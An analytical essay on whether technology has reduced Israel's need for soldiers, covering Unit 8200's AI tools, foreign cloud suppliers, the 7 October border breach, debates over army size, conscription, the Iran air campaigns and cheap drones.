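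Two former officials told the Washington Post that an internal audit found one language-processing tool less accurate than a human officer would have been. Software also struggled with code words. Hamas members often used the Arabic word for "watermelon" to mean a bomb, and the system couldn't tell their conversations from those about fruit. Mimran, who supports military AI, thought it had transformed the pace of targeting but not the quality. Comparing error rates with and without the tools would test the IDF's claim, but its statement includes no such figures.

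### Foreign cloud and AI suppliers

Unit 8200 considered hiring outside data-mining experts such as the American firm Palantir, but decided to build its own software. It still relied on foreign companies for storage and some processing. According to Daily Sabah's *Microsoft curbs some services to Israel over mass Gaza surveillance*, journalists found that the military used Microsoft's Azure cloud to compile, transcribe and translate intercepted calls and messages. It then cross-checked the results with its own targeting systems. The army's linguists used to do the transcription and translation, and a foreign supplier can withdraw a service that replaces them.

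The Guardian reported on 6 August 2025 that an Israeli military unit was using Azure to store recordings from mass surveillance of Palestinians, which Microsoft's terms prohibit. Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review nine days later. On 25 September its president told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025) that the company had disabled specific cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. He said it had found evidence supporting parts of the report, including the use of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft had examined only its own business records, not the ministry's data.

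The effect on the army was probably limited. Unit 8200 appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the Guardian's report, and intelligence sources said it planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Israeli military officials said they had expected the cut-off and backed up the data, Lawfare reported. They denied any damage, but they would have had reason to deny it whether or not there was any.

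Microsoft's final account of the affair, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* (2026), says that the company still provides the ministry with software, professional services, and Azure cloud and AI services, including translation. The company is changing how it reviews national security contracts before signing them. The general manager of its Israeli subsidiary has left, and Microsoft has put the subsidiary under its French management, according to IHRB's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*.

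In November 2026, The Guardian cited leaked documents and military sources in reporting that the IDF had uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to an Amazon data centre near Tel Aviv early in the war, to use the company's facial recognition software. Amazon replied that it has no "visibility" into what customers run in its cloud, and the IDF declined to discuss its contracts (The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims*).

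Erez Askal, head of Israel's national AI effort, warned the same month that dependence on foreign AI companies threatens the country's sovereignty. He wants Israel to develop its own AI and data centres, The Jerusalem Post's *Israel faces sovereignty threat from foreign AI control, AI chief warns* reported. That would make it harder for a supplier to cut off the army's access, but Israel would need more of its scarce engineers to build and run the AI and data centres.

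## Has technology reduced the number of soldiers Israel needs?

Technology lets Israel strike distant enemies without an invading army, but it has not reduced the number of soldiers Israel needs overall, mainly because holding ground still takes so many. On 7 October 2023 Hamas fighters broke through a border that Israel had fitted with sensors and remote-controlled guns, partly so that fewer soldiers could guard it. By August 2026 Israel had about four times as many battalions on the Gaza and Lebanese fronts as before the attack, and the IDF says it is short of about 12,000 soldiers.

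### The Gaza border on 7 October 2023

Before the attack, the Gaza border was known as a leading example of how sensors and machine learning could reduce the need for human guards without weakening security, according to The Conversation. Towers along the fence carried cameras and machine guns, linked to thermal sensors, radar and optical detectors. The system was partly automated and partly remote-controlled, The Spokesman-Review reported. Observers in a control room watched the border on screens and could fire the guns, known as "See-Shoot", at anyone approaching the fence.

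This works well against a few infiltrators at a time, because one observer can cover a stretch of fence that would otherwise need a patrol. But the observers depended on cameras and communication links that Hamas could destroy. Shortly before 6:30 a.m., a rocket barrage sent soldiers into shelters. Snipers shot out the cameras while drones bombed watchtowers, communication towers and the guns. Hamas said it used 35 drones in the first strike, according to Ynetnews' *Step-by-step*, but security experts who studied the footage thought there were more than 100.

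Globes' *Israel's defense undone by reliance on technology* pointed out that anyone could have bought such drones on the internet. Three observation balloons were supposed to provide a second line of surveillance, but all had stopped working weeks earlier and were not due to be repaired until after the holidays. Hamas flew over the barrier and broke through it with heavy machinery, and its designers had planned for neither.

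Stars and Stripes (2023) reported that the fighters breached the fence at 29 points and met little resistance because much of the army was in the West Bank. It quoted Matthew Levitt, an American counterterrorism researcher, who said that the barrier's best feature was the warning it gave, and that without warning "it's still just a fence". The Middle East Institute observed that an enemy can also destroy remotely operated guns from a distance.

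The sensors probably reduced the number of guards the IDF needed on ordinary days. But when they failed, the IDF suddenly needed all the soldiers the sensors had replaced, and most of those soldiers were elsewhere.

### Fewer linguists and more engineers in Unit 8200

An early warning would have given the army time to bring those soldiers back. Some former officers blame its absence partly on changes at Unit 8200, which Yossi Sariel had commanded since February 2021. Their claims come from the Washington Post investigation in the NZ Herald, and all of them rest on unnamed sources:

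- Three people said that Sariel and other intelligence leaders cut Arabic language specialists, removed several leaders they considered resistant to AI, and disbanded some groups that did not work on data mining.
- One person said that by October 2023, 60% of the unit's staff worked in engineering and technology, twice as many as a decade earlier.
- Two former senior leaders said that the focus on technology had weakened a "culture of warning" in which even junior analysts could take their concerns straight to top commanders. An experienced analyst had uncovered Hamas's plans for breaking into Israel, but could not get a meeting with the unit's top commanders in time.

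We cannot tell from the 60% figure how many Arabic speakers the unit lost, since the number of engineers could have risen without anyone else leaving. Some of the critics may also have lost arguments with Sariel or lost their jobs, which could have biased their accounts. The analyst's story matters most because it concerns the warning itself. It suggests that the unit still had people who could find the plan, but that its commanders were harder to reach.

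Intelligence officials also noticed a sudden surge in Hamas's communications, but border guards did not act on the alert and may never have received it, according to The Times of Israel's *Troops recount rockets forced them to hide, blinding the IDF*. More sensors would not have helped if nobody acted on what they detected.

Commanders also believed that Hamas did not want a war. Israeli intelligence made a similar mistake about Egypt and Syria in 1973, without AI, so the reorganisation can't be the whole explanation, though it may have made the mistake about Hamas harder to correct.

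Ben Kimon (2026) reported in *Three years after Oct. 7, IDF changes as Hamas, Hezbollah endure* that Military Intelligence has since tried to restore the role of human judgement. It gives more prominence to minority assessments and less weight to reassuring signs. It has expanded the study of Islam and Arab culture, opened a warning centre that covers several fronts, and set up another unit to process information with AI. The new approach therefore adds analysts and training to the technology, whereas Sariel had hoped software would take over much of the linguists' work.

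### The dispute over the small and smart army

The attack discredited the idea of a "small and smart army", a phrase that The Jerusalem Post traces to Ehud Barak, the chief of staff in 1991. The plan was to keep a fairly small, high-tech standing force and call up the reserves in an emergency. This suited short wars, but Israel's wars were already getting longer, from 34 days in Lebanon in 2006 to 50 days in Gaza in 2014. Ortal and Yadai complained that the small army had also become expensive, using up precision weapons and interceptors.

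Itzhak Brik, a retired major general, had attacked the idea of a small, technology-based army before the war. In *IDF's Ground Forces are not presently combat-ready* (2022), he wrote that four successive chiefs of staff had favoured such an army because they thought large wars were over. He added that the armed groups in Gaza and Lebanon had meanwhile acquired some 150,000 rockets and missiles, and that Israel might have to fight on five fronts at once.

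Brik also thought that soldiers' training had not kept up with the new equipment. Most reserve tank units had not properly learned to use the system that helps crews follow the battle and hit targets. Aviv Kochavi, then chief of staff, wanted every battalion to be able to fly intelligence drones, guide artillery and coordinate air strikes, but only a few could. If Brik was right, technology required more of soldiers' time just as the army was cutting reservists' training.

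Three weeks into the war, Brik admitted to Israel National News that he had been wrong to expect Israel's political quarrels to discourage reservists, who turned up in huge numbers. He wanted at least one division ready for war at all times. For Gaza, though, he recommended a siege, bombing and attacks on weak points, and advised against sending in large forces.

Azar Gat, a military historian at Tel Aviv University, replied to Brik in March 2024 with *Expanding Israel's Ground Forces or Prioritizing Technology?*. He argued that the Gaza Division had enough troops on 7 October but had not made them ready. Some were on holiday leave, and those who remained were not in their positions or vehicles at dawn. Gat thought even the 400 combat soldiers and 12 tanks reportedly left in the area could have stopped the attack if they had been in place and supported by helicopters and drones on standby.

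Eado Hecht and Eitan Shamir disagreed with Gat in the BESA Center's *Does Israel Need a Large Army If It Has Advanced Technology?* (2024). The front was about 60 kilometres wide, so 400 soldiers would have meant one every 150 metres, and 12 tanks one every five kilometres. In practice the defenders would have gathered at strongpoints, but they would also have had to cover 29 breaches. Gat is surely right that alert troops would have saved many lives, but it is much less certain that so few could have held the whole line.

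### The number of soldiers in the Gaza war

Gat argued more broadly that technology had given the IDF its main advantage in Gaza, apart from the courage of its troops. Ground forces, aircraft and intelligence units shared data and could quickly find and kill Hamas fighters in streets and tunnels. Trophy, a system that shoots down incoming anti-tank weapons, protected armoured vehicles. He concluded that Israel should spend mainly on such technology, fill the gaps in existing units, and expand cheap local defence forces near the border, but not add field divisions.

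His own figures show that Israel won these battles with a large army, so technology was not making up for a lack of soldiers. The IDF called up about 300,000 reservists in addition to its standing forces. They faced around 30,000 fighters in Gaza and a similar number in Lebanon, so the reservists alone outnumbered the enemy five to one. Many of them were guarding borders or moving supplies, though, and the ratio in any particular battle could be very different.

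Gat also notes that Israel sent four divisions into northern Gaza, more than it used against the whole Egyptian army in 1967 or 1973. He attributes this to the tunnels and dense cities in which Hamas fought. The IDF had far better technology in 2023 than in 1967 and faced a much smaller enemy, yet it used more divisions. In this kind of war, the terrain and the enemy's tactics affected the number of troops Israel used more than the quality of their equipment did.

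Technology may instead have reduced casualties. A former senior officer told The Jerusalem Post that at least 5,000 more soldiers would have died without the IDF's AI and data systems. He did not explain the estimate, and he had an interest in defending systems he helped design. The evidence for Trophy is more convincing, since even Hecht and Shamir, who think the IDF overspends on technology, credit it with saving hundreds of fighters. With fewer casualties, the army needs fewer replacements, but it still has to send the soldiers in the first place.

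Hecht and Shamir argue that Israel had too few troops to attack all of Gaza at once or to fight a major ground campaign in Lebanon at the same time. It had to take Gaza one area after another, which prolonged the war until most of the reservists had to go home. The IDF had earlier dismissed about 170,000 people from the reserves, and those it kept needed almost three weeks of retraining before they could attack. Hecht and Shamir wanted at least two more armoured or mechanised divisions, even if these had less advanced equipment.

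Gat attributes the delay in Lebanon mainly to an American veto and to the doubtful benefits of occupying the south. Hecht and Shamir accept that the army had to leave quiet areas in Gaza for civilians. So more divisions would not necessarily have ended the war quickly. Their argument that the army is too small is stronger for a long war than for the first offensive, because an army with enough soldiers to invade may still have too few to keep fighting for years.

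In *The "Cavalry Army" Becomes the "Hi-Tech Army"* (2025), Gat acknowledged that the war had shown ground forces to be essential, but he still rejected the view that the IDF was too small, since it could mobilise about 350,000 people. Brik also held to his earlier view. In Cohen's interview *חיים על נס* ("Living on a miracle", 2026), he said that 20 years of cuts had removed two-thirds of the ground army's strength, and that Israel had not won decisively on any front because it lacked the ability to do so.

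### More battalions on every front

The IDF has in practice accepted much of Brik's case. Yehoshua (2026), in *IDF pushes manpower revolution to avert crisis amid shortage of 12,000 soldiers*, compared its deployments in August 2026 with those on the eve of the war:

| Front | Before 7 October 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaza | 2 brigades, 4 battalions | 5 brigades, 16 battalions |
| Lebanon | 2 brigades, 4 battalions | 8 brigades, 15 battalions |
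| Syria | 1 brigade | 3 brigades |

The IDF has also created a division with five new reserve brigades for the Jordan Valley. On the Gaza and Lebanese fronts alone, it has 23 more battalions than before. Keeping them there takes many more people than are on duty on any given day, because reservists have to go home. If each reservist serves ten weeks a year, the army needs about five battalions to keep one in place all year, or about 120 if reservists fill all 23 places. Conscripts fill some of them, so the real number is lower, but this rotation explains how an army that can mobilise 350,000 people can struggle to hold a few strips of land.

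Senior officers told Yehoshua that combat forces have grown by tens of percentage points since the attack, yet the IDF reports a shortage of about 12,000 soldiers, including some 7,500 combat troops. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF recalls discharged soldiers amid manpower crisis* put the shortage at about 15,000 in November. An opinion article, Ynetnews' *The IDF can't do it all, it's time to scale back*, objects that officers' figures keep changing and argues that the army should give up some missions. The size of the shortage depends on what the government asks the army to do, so withdrawing from some of the land Israel holds would reduce it without new recruits or robots.

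IDF chief of staff Eyal Zamir said at a memorial event for David Ben-Gurion on 16 November 2026 that the IDF "must expand" and that it lacks fighters, according to The Yeshiva World's *SHORT ON SOLDIERS*. He also supports unmanned systems, but evidently does not expect them to meet the army's needs soon enough.

### Exemptions, length of service and exhaustion

Many ultra-Orthodox men, known in Israel as Haredim, do not serve, so technology is not to blame for the whole shortage. About 14,000 Haredi men reach military age each year. Yehoshua (2026), in *IDF needs 12,000 more soldiers as political compromises threaten Haredi recruitment efforts*, expected about 4,300 to enlist in 2026, up from 2,800 the year before. The Jerusalem Post forecast 4,800. Of roughly 4,000 current recruits, only about 900 joined combat units, and a similar number preferred technology jobs that would help them in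 civilian life.

Suppose that 5,000 men in each year's group stayed exempt as full-time religious students and the other 9,000 enlisted. If a quarter of those recruits went to combat units, the army would gain 2,250 combat soldiers a year. With each serving 36 months, it would have about 6,750 at a time, nearly enough to cover the reported shortage of 7,500. Getting 9,000 recruits a year is politically very difficult, but such a change in conscription could have as much effect as a great deal of automation.

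The IDF also wants a law that sets service at 36 months. Extending a 32-month term to 36 months, for example, would increase the number of conscripts serving at any time by an eighth, without any additional recruits.

Exhaustion, by contrast, increases the number of soldiers Israel needs. Thousands of soldiers with burnout left the military during the war, and in November 2026 the IDF was recalling combat soldiers who had finished their compulsory service only months earlier. Reservists described failing businesses and family problems. The army is also losing engineers and programmers to better-paid civilian jobs, so it can't easily make up for missing infantry with software.

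### Air campaigns against Iran

Israel's wars with Iran show how much technology can do when the army does not have to occupy territory. On 13 June 2025 Israel began a 12-day campaign in which its aircraft struck nuclear sites, air defences and missile launchers, and killed senior commanders and nuclear scientists. Years of intelligence work had located these targets, and Mossad agents launched drones from inside Iran. American bombers attacked three nuclear sites on 22 June. The United States and Israel began a second campaign on 28 February 2026, again relying mainly on aircraft and missiles.

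Gat argued in 2024 that distant enemies such as Iran were a task for the air force, perhaps with special forces, and that more ground divisions would be of no use against them. The June campaign supports his argument. Air power gave Israel an ability that more infantry could not have provided, but it did not free any divisions for other work, because Israel never had an army that could invade Iran, more than 1,000 kilometres away.

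Bombing also did not settle what happened to Iran's highly enriched uranium, and international inspectors could not verify its location after the June campaign. Aircraft cannot search the ruins of a building they have destroyed or stop someone from moving its contents. To keep fighters away from its border communities, Israel has to keep soldiers in southern Lebanon and Gaza, but Brik says they are spread too thinly to control the territory.

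Sensors and software used to warn of an attack can collect far more information than people can, and can flag unusual events. Someone still has to decide that the enemy means to attack, persuade commanders and send troops. This may not take many people, but they need knowledge and access that the unit can't replace quickly in an emergency.

### Cheap drones

Israel's advantage in the air is also narrowing. Israel pioneered military drones, but its enemies can now afford to buy or make basic ones. GNET (2023) noted that some of the drones Hamas used against the border's sensors and communication towers were relatively cheap and home-made. Hezbollah used drones on a large scale in the war that followed.

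Michael Handel described this problem with technological leads in 1981. Despite his confidence in technology, Gat wrote in 2025 that the IDF had prepared poorly for enemy drones and had far too few simple tactical drones of its own. Hecht and Shamir think that cheap civilian models can do most of what the army needs, and that the army should distribute them widely instead of giving expensive ones to a few specialist units. *From rifles to drones*, a November 2026 opinion article in The Jerusalem Post, compares the drone to the rifle as a basic combat tool and asks whether the IDF will adapt its training before its enemies outpace it.

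A drone in every platoon would give Israeli infantry better information and more firepower, but soldiers would have to learn to use it and would need protection against enemy drones. An army that guards a border with a few expensive posts is particularly vulnerable to cheap drones, because the enemy has only a few targets to destroy.
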